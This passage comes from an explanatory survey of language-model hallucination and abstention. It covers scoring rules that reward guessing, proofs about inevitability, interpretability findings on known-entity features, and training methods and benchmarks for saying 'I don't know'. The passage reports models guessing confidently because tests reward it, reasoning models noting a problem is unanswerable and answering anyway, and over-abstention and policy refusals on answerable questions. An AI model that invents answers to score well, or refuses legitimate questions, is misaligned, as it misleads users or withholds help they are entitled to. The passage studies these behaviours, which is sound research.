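Setting this above zero and multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). A guess with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 under ordinary grading and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 with the penalty.

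| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess at 60% confidence | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. If the harm of calling a fraudster is 99 times the benefit of reaching the right company, a system should give out a phone number only when it is more than 99% sure the number is correct. A much lower threshold would do for a guess at the meaning of an odd saying.

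Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

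The paper's revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds experiments with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt stated that abstaining would receive no credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate under the ordinary instructions because it abstained more often.

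The same paper tested whether a simple remedy for hallucination would look worthwhile under each scoring method. A model answered each question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained if not. The table shows average scores, where 1 means every answer was right. In the last two columns, the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score with stated penalty, without the check | With it |
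|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected it every time, but would have adopted it for every model using the stated penalty.

The models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero under the penalties of 3 and 9 points, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, is named for this difference between abstaining more as the threshold rises and abstaining enough to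 meet it.

These experiments show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing and that models respond to a stated rule, but not how much of the guessing in released chatbots comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. Measuring that would require training similar models under different rules and comparing them. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that a developer will accept lower accuracy for fewer errors. Users seldom state a threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the stakes may still misjudge them in an ordinary conversation.

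The incentive also depends on which questions a test contains. "No such number exists" is a definite answer, and ordinary grading gives it a full point when it is correct. Tests with unanswerable questions, such as SQuAD 2.0, therefore reward a system for recognising when the answer is not there. If everything a test asks about exists, a model gains nothing by saying that something doesn't, whatever the penalty for errors.

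Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing convincing and the test gives no credit for reporting that, guessing is still the best strategy.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers argue that no training or scoring could end hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define the correct answers as a computable function, meaning one that some program could work out, that assigns exactly one output to every possible input. They treat a language model as a computable function too. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, at least one of its outputs differs from the correct one.

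The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all the questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. A slightly stronger construction makes the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 to n, so every model is wrong infinitely often.

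The theorem therefore establishes that every model fails to reproduce some set of correct answers. Xu and colleagues construct those answers so that the models fail, and the theorem does not identify any error about the actual world. They do list real problems that are too hard for today's models to solve in general, such as deciding whether some of the integers in a long list add up to a given total. Looking up a telephone number requires almost no computation, so the theorem does not explain why a model would invent one.

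In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues argue that even infinitely many errors can matter very little if they occur on questions people almost never ask. They conclude that inevitability results of this type cannot explain the errors people meet in practice. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) bases the claim of inevitability on a different premise, that training data cannot fully cover an open world.

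In the formal definition used by Xu and colleagues, each input has a single correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. They are less strict in their discussion, where they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a useful model may decline any number of questions. But once it answers a question from outside its training data, they can construct a set of correct answers that makes it wrong. They also state that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside sources, such as a search engine or a database.

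Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It answers anything covered by its calculator or its database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

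The two sides' results are compatible. Xu and colleagues show that no model can give the correct output for every input under every possible set of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a system can avoid all false statements if abstaining does not count as one. Their example works like a library catalogue, which reports an empty result for anything it does not hold, and it is about as limited. It does not show that a chatbot that answers questions on any subject could also avoid all false statements. To do that, the chatbot would have to be uncertain whenever its answer would be wrong, and a model that has learned a falsehood from thousands of web pages may not be.

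Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers can choose a balance between the two, but choosing well requires a model that can detect when it lacks an answer.

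### How a model separates known names from unknown ones

Models do contain a signal of roughly this kind. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions are active only when the text concerns something a person can name, such as a particular topic.

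The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether Gemma could supply facts about each. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names.

A few directions separated the two groups across all four categories, most clearly in the middle layers. One was active on the real names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", the last given as the title of a Beatles song.

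To find out whether these directions affect what the model does, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running. They added a multiple of a direction d to the model's internal numbers x:

x_new = x + α × d

The researchers put 100 questions about unknown items to the chat version of the smaller Gemma in each of several runs. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them. With the unknown-name direction added, it declined almost all of them and also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly less common. Altering the model's weights so it could no longer use the unknown-name direction reduced refusals sharply.

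The opposite change, adding the known-name direction, made the model invent details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The unmodified model had declined to answer when asked about him.

The additions were about twice the size of the numbers they altered, and additions that large might disrupt a model whatever their direction. For comparison, the researchers added ten randomly chosen directions at the same strength. The larger Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

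The unknown-name direction also seems to interfere with recall. Gemma normally collects information about a name at the name's last token, and later parts of the network copy the relevant fact from there to where the answer begins. When the direction is active, those parts attend less to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, before Google trained it to decline questions. The later training apparently connected refusal to a distinction already present in the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports evidence that models' confidence also affects their behaviour.

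In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million simpler features, traced how these influenced one another on particular prompts, and tested the resulting explanations by strengthening or weakening features in the real model. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude normally writes "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it wrote "Sacramento".

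Claude declines questions about people by default, which Anthropic reports as a "counter-intuitive result". A group of features promotes a reply that Claude cannot answer, and stays active unless something suppresses it. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which suppress the refusal, so Claude answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated features for known answers, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

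This default partly replaces the empty result, since the model declines unless it finds a reason to answer. The evidence for it is narrower than the evidence from Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They describe these examples as proof that such mechanisms exist in certain contexts, which leaves open how often Claude relies on this one.

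### Familiarity is not existence

In both models, the signal reflects whether a name is familiar, but a searcher needs to know whether the thing exists. Familiar names often belong to real things, because people write more about real things. The model invents an answer when a familiar name refers to nothing real, and withholds one when a real thing has an unfamiliar name.

| | The name is familiar to the model | The name is unfamiliar |
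|---|---|---|
| The thing exists | It answers, usually correctly | It declines, although an answer exists |
| The thing does not exist | It may invent an answer | It declines, correctly |

The unknown-name direction that Ferrando and colleagues found cannot distinguish an obscure player from an imaginary one. They took their players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, so the "unknown" ones were real things about which Gemma could recall nothing, but the direction is also active on the nonexistent Wilson Brown. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name directions were active more often on these, although every song was real. A model that declines to discuss a new song can therefore correctly say that it does not know the song, but not that the song does not exist.

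An invented name can seem familiar if its parts are familiar. "Jevin's theory of social echoes" combines a real academic's first name with words close to "echo chambers", and invented software packages often have names a programmer might well have chosen. Nobody has shown that known-name features caused the false answers in those cases, but a signal that responds to familiar words would offer little protection against such answers.

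A real name can also suppress refusal when the model lacks the fact requested. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the study's example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to turn off the default refusal even if the model cannot recall the answer. The model can also recall something false about a familiar name. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later experiment that included Arabic prompts, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the features for known entities still affected that answer.

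The Instamart customer's question has the same structure as the one about Karpathy. Instamart is a real company with many users, so its name probably appears often in the training data of a model trained on the web, but the telephone line does not exist. If a chatbot relies on the kind of mechanism found in Claude, the company's name will suppress the refusal, and something else will have to prevent the model from supplying a number.

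## Training and testing models to say that something does not exist, 2023 to 2026

Further training is the obvious way to stop a model from inventing a phone number for a line that does not exist, but the right examples are hard to find. Nobody has a list of what a given model can recall, so marking "I don't know" as the correct answer to a question may stop one model from inventing an answer but stop another from giving a fact it had learned. In most research on this problem, models answer from memory, without a search tool.

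### Training a model to express doubt

An early solution was to sort training questions by whether the model could already answer them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each question once, then labelled the question "certain" if the answer was right and "uncertain" if it was wrong. They then trained the model on texts containing the question, the correct answer, a fixed query about whether it was sure, and the words "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the label. In use, the software adds the same query after the model's answer and checks which of the two phrases the model gives a higher probability.

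A second version needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers measure how much its answers vary:

u = − Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer a. Ten identical answers give u = 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. Zhang and colleagues labelled the half of the questions with the highest u "uncertain". This version did better than the first in eight of twelve comparisons, although it has a blind spot. A falsehood that the model repeats every time has a u of 0, so the question counts as certain.

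The team trained three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and tested them on three sets of questions that contradicted common sense or asked about made-up concepts. The models refused to answer 87% to 99% of these questions. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data refused between 1% and 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse.

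Those three sets contained only questions that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. For answerable questions, Zhang and colleagues used average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On one set of factual questions, the largest model scored 94.4 after R-Tuning and 94.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects absent from the training data, the largest model scored 77.3 after R-Tuning and 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the middle-sized model scored lower after R-Tuning, 74.6 against 78.1.

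R-Tuning also gives the model only one way to express doubt, "I am unsure," which has to cover both real facts the model cannot recall and things that never existed.

### Rewarding abstention

R-Tuning trains a model to imitate fixed texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reply 1 point if it was correct, 0 if it abstained and −1 if it was wrong. The training method they used, called GRPO, compares each reply with the others in its group:

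advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A reply with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model writes four replies, of which one abstains and three are wrong. The mean reward is −0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. If two replies are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the abstention has a negative advantage. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely in the opposite case. This is in effect a confidence threshold of 50%, which Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule also produces when the penalty is one point.

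Wei and colleagues compared this with a simpler reward that gave −1 for abstentions as well as errors. They also built their own version of R-Tuning, in which a model answered each training question 256 times. If none of the answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". The table shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without documents to consult.

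| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning, as Wei and colleagues built it | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

TruthRL removed almost two-thirds of the errors and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy dropped more in another model, Qwen2.5 7B, where right answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9% and wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7%.

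The reward for abstaining sets how confident a model should be before it guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns a, guessing has the higher expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama with each of these rewards and gave it retrieved documents to read, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it cut right answers by more, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

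Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain in subjects it handles well. Before this training, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. After training with the R-Tuning variant, it abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. After training with TruthRL, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

*KARL* (2026) reports a weakness in fixed rewards of this kind. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always has the advantage there. The model may soon abstain in every reply. All the rewards in a group are then equal, so no reply has an advantage, and learning stops before the model has tried answers that might have been right. The paper calls this an "abstention trap" and proposes a reward that takes account of what the model can answer. Wei and colleagues' models kept answering, so the trap is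 not inevitable, but it is probably more likely with a model that starts out mostly wrong.

Wei and colleagues tried giving a model a point for abstaining on questions it had failed before training, but the average result was slightly worse. They think the fixed list of failed questions went out of date as the model changed.

### Choosing a threshold after training

A developer can also leave the model as it is and suppress answers that look unreliable. This requires a confidence score, such as the share of ten repeated answers that agree, and a threshold below which the system abstains. Conformal methods choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

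One such procedure starts with n questions whose answers the developer knows. For each possible threshold λ, let W(λ) be the number of questions that the model answers wrongly with a score of at least λ. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

[ W(λ) + 1 ] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the model gets the next question wrong. If new questions come from the same source as the test questions, the chance that the system answers a new one wrongly is then, on average, at most α. With 999 test questions and α at 5%, the threshold may let through no more than 49 wrong answers. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), using agreement among repeated answers.

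The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so a larger share of the answers it gives can be wrong. If the system in the example answers 600 of the 999 questions and gets 49 wrong, about 8% of its answers are false. A system that abstains on every question also satisfies the guarantee.

The condition about the source of the questions matters more when the thing asked about does not exist. If a developer chooses a threshold using questions about companies that have telephone lines, the guarantee does not cover questions about companies that have none. The developer could add questions of the second kind, with "there is no such line" as the right answer, but would have to know how often real users ask them.

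### How other training erodes abstention

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing, as most tests do. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models this way on competition mathematics and measured how often they answered "I don't know" to unanswerable questions before and after. The rate fell for every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after, although the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know.

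The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create these by removing a condition from a solvable problem or making one vague. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers "beginning with 1", and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has infinitely many solutions. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, whereas the model trained on the mixture replied that it did not know.

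With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. With the same mixture, the smallest model still declined only 4% of the word problems. It began to abstain reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. About 13% of the edited problems in a sample that two of the researchers checked were faulty, so the training must sometimes have rewarded models for refusing to solve a solvable problem.

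Shi and colleagues also report that the habit of refusing unanswerable questions carried over from mathematics to general knowledge. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 9% to 99%. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so the results don't rule out that the model had learned to say "I don't know" to nearly every question outside mathematics.

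*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some had no known answer or rested on a false premise. Others left out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about a drug dosed per kilogram. The team tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

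Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training improves most. Letting them reason at greater length made their answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. More reasoning had a mixed effect on OpenAI's o1.

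Another comparison used Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Imitating good replies and learning from people's preferences made the models abstain more often on most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made them abstain less. The imitation stage also reduced abstention on questions with missing details, perhaps because its training examples included few such questions.

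The reasoning models often wrote that something was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Models could also identify package names they had invented as invented. Both findings suggest that some of the necessary information is present but does not reach the reply. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, an instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without greatly increasing wrong abstentions. Llama models abstained about equally often whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters.

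The program that judged the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Only the false-premise questions come close to asking about something that does not exist. Asking for the dog's weight when a question omits it is a different skill from recognising that a drug is imaginary.

### Sixty thousand invented names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether 23 models would say that something does not exist. They used 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were names of things such as events, places and books. Their software made new terms by splicing words and swapping them into real terms. For example, it joined "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made names by adding a distinctive word or phrase to a common pattern,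 which produced "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

Jung and Gonen asked whether each concept existed. In other questions, they assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it appeared or where it came from. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify replies in which the model abstained, and counted all other replies as hallucinations.

Six widely used open models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Google's Gemma 3 12B raised both averages, with rates of 46.5% and 86.7%. The other five averaged about 10% and 23%, so they also hallucinated more often on questions about meaning. The table gives results for a subset of 1,060 terms.

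| Model | Whether it exists | What it means | When it appeared | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

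Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of these, explained the meaning of an invented term 41.6% of the time, more often than the two older Gemini Flash models. Its rate for invented names was lower, at 30.8%.

People who look for something usually assume that it exists. The Instamart customer asked for a support number without asking whether there was one, so the higher rates are the better guide to ordinary use. The higher rates are also a reason to ask first whether the thing exists, though this would not always work. Dave Gaudreau asked Meta AI whether a number belonged to Facebook, and it wrongly said yes.

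Questions about what the invented terms mean may overstate the problem, because some of the terms can be interpreted. One is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read it sensibly, even if no doctor has ever written it. Questions about when such a condition was first identified leave less room for interpretation, and Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on them 14.1% of the time.

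Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. Among Qwen 3 models, the hallucination rate on the meaning of terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama's rate nearly doubled, from 26.4% at 8 billion parameters to 50.9% at 70 billion. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

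Reasoning models did poorly on questions about the meaning of terms, in line with Kirichenko and colleagues' results. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated on 54.8% of those questions at its low reasoning setting and 41.0% at medium. This drop may not contradict the finding that more reasoning makes abstention worse, because the rates cover only finished replies, and at medium the model finished only 80% of its replies within the length limit. The unfinished ones may have concerned the most difficult terms.

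#### False claims inside abstentions

A reply that abstains can still contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen fact-checked 64 abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 (17.2% of the total) included false ones. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there was no well-known event of that name, but falsely added that a train derailment in Atlanta had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Such replies count as abstentions, so the benchmark's hallucination rates leave out the falsehoods in them.

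#### An empty search as proof of nonexistence

Jung and Gonen treated a concept as nonexistent if a search for it returned an empty result. They searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for every generated phrase in four capitalization patterns and discarded any that occurred even once. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They later removed some of the names that shared a common pattern.

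An exact-match search misses things recorded under slightly different wording, as library catalogues did. It also misses more when the collection is smaller. Of the discarded phrases, 3,402 occurred in Dolma exactly once, so many of them would have been mistaken for inventions if the collection had been somewhat smaller. Dolma also contains nothing written after 2023.

Jung and Gonen made two further checks on a sample of 2,260 concepts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with Google Search, identified 104 of them (4.6%) as real. They also generated alternative wordings and found at least one in Dolma for 156 concepts (6.9%). They treat the second figure as an upper limit, because 13 of the 42 alternatives they inspected meant something else. Together, the two groups make up at most 11.5% of the sample. Removing either group changed no model's hallucination rate by more than 1.7 percentage points,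 so mistaking real concepts for nonexistent ones does not explain the results, though it would matter more to someone asking about one particular term.

#### Invented and rare concepts

Jung and Gonen also asked the models about real concepts. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Part of their success therefore probably came from a general tendency to abstain.

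Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on real concepts that appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common concepts. The wording of the abstentions was also similar for invented and rare concepts, and different for common ones. Jung and Gonen suggest that researchers can therefore use invented concepts to study how models handle rare ones. But this is a problem for searchers because, as the research on known-entity features suggests, an abstention mostly indicates that a name is unfamiliar rather than that the thing does not exist.

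### Why an abstention rate needs a second number

*Know2Guess* (2026), another test of small open models, reports how often a model abstains when it should and how often it abstains on questions that have an expected answer. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a question was unanswerable given that the model abstained, calculated from those rates with Bayes' theorem. One column is for the case where half of all questions are unanswerable, and the other is for the case where one in ten is.

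| Model | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should answer | Probability unanswerable, if half are | Probability unanswerable, if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 74% | 24% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 93.9% | 3.6% | 96% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5% | 5.7% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8% | 32.9% | 71% | 21% |
| A program that always abstains | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

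Qwen3-8B has a perfect score in the first column, but so would a program that never answers. Its abstentions are much less informative than those of the Mistral model, which fails to abstain on 6% of the unanswerable questions. If a tenth of questions are unanswerable, about three in four of Qwen3-8B's abstentions are on questions that have an answer.

Besides over-abstention, the second column includes some cases where the model was right to withhold an answer because it would have been wrong. A model may also abstain for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 67% of the questions in *Know2Guess* with what the test classed as a policy refusal, the kind of reply that a developer intends for forbidden requests. A searcher can learn as little from such a reply as from the SEC's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records.

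### The newest commercial models

AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is the most widely reported test of abstention in current models. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the models answer without a search tool. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it penalises wrong guesses but not abstentions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). As with the TruthRL reward, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

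A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the correct one.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, although it answers 68% of questions correctly, more than any other model. The published figures for both models are enough to estimate how their replies divide and how they would score if errors were penalized more heavily.

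| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Abstentions and partial answers | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | 18 | −130 |

When Fable 5.1 lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon did so about one time in nine. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on the list, at 4%. So a leading commercial model can abstain often and still answer most questions correctly. The last two rows assume that the models would give the same replies under a harsher rule, but the models might abstain more if the prompt stated that rule.

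The hallucination rate alone is as misleading as an abstention rate alone. In an earlier version of the ranking, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can reach that figure by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, or by declining nearly every question.

The Fable figures may also include replies from two models. When Fable declines a question, Anthropic sometimes passes it to another of its models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted these substitute answers in its scores for Fable 5, and that they were used for roughly 8% of the tasks in a different set of tests. The entry for Fable 5.1 has a similar label, so an unknown share of its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions may come from the substitute.

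AA-Omniscience tests recall of real facts, so a high score does not show whether a model would recognise an invented court case or software package. Gemini 3.6 Flash's results on invented terms show how much the wording of a question can matter.

Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its blog post gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) documented these changes from archived copies of the page. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate.

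When the rate is 4.2%, a variation of a few points is as large as the rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, the technical document OpenAI publishes with a model, contained "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not even give the number of questions. Without knowing what OpenAI asked and how often Astra declined to answer, a reader cannot tell whether the improvement over Sol came from better recall, more abstention or easier questions.

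## Search tools, retrieved evidence and abstention, 2024 to 2026

A search tool might give a model a sign that something does not exist, which its memory lacks, because a search for that thing should find nothing. Jung and Gonen, whose invented terms misled many models, noticed that web search helped the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain in many cases. These versions can search before they answer, and the search probably helped because it returned no matches.

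Jung and Gonen did not measure the effect of web search, but they doubt that it solves the problem. When a search finds only a few pages about a rare but real term, the model may still invent details about it. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about things that do exist, so the model abstains when it should answer. Some organisations cannot let a model search the web for reasons of privacy, safety or cost. They often work in fields such as health and national security, where errors do the most harm.

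Invented words are also the easiest case. Most search tools that developers connect to language models use top-k retrieval, so when nothing matches the query, the model usually receives text about something else rather than an empty result. Whether search restores the signal depends on what the model does with that text.

### Relevant documents that do not answer the question

A document can be about the right subject and still not contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient context for a question if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the documents. A document that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the document adds that Ali took the train from Paris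 to Marseille, it is sufficient.

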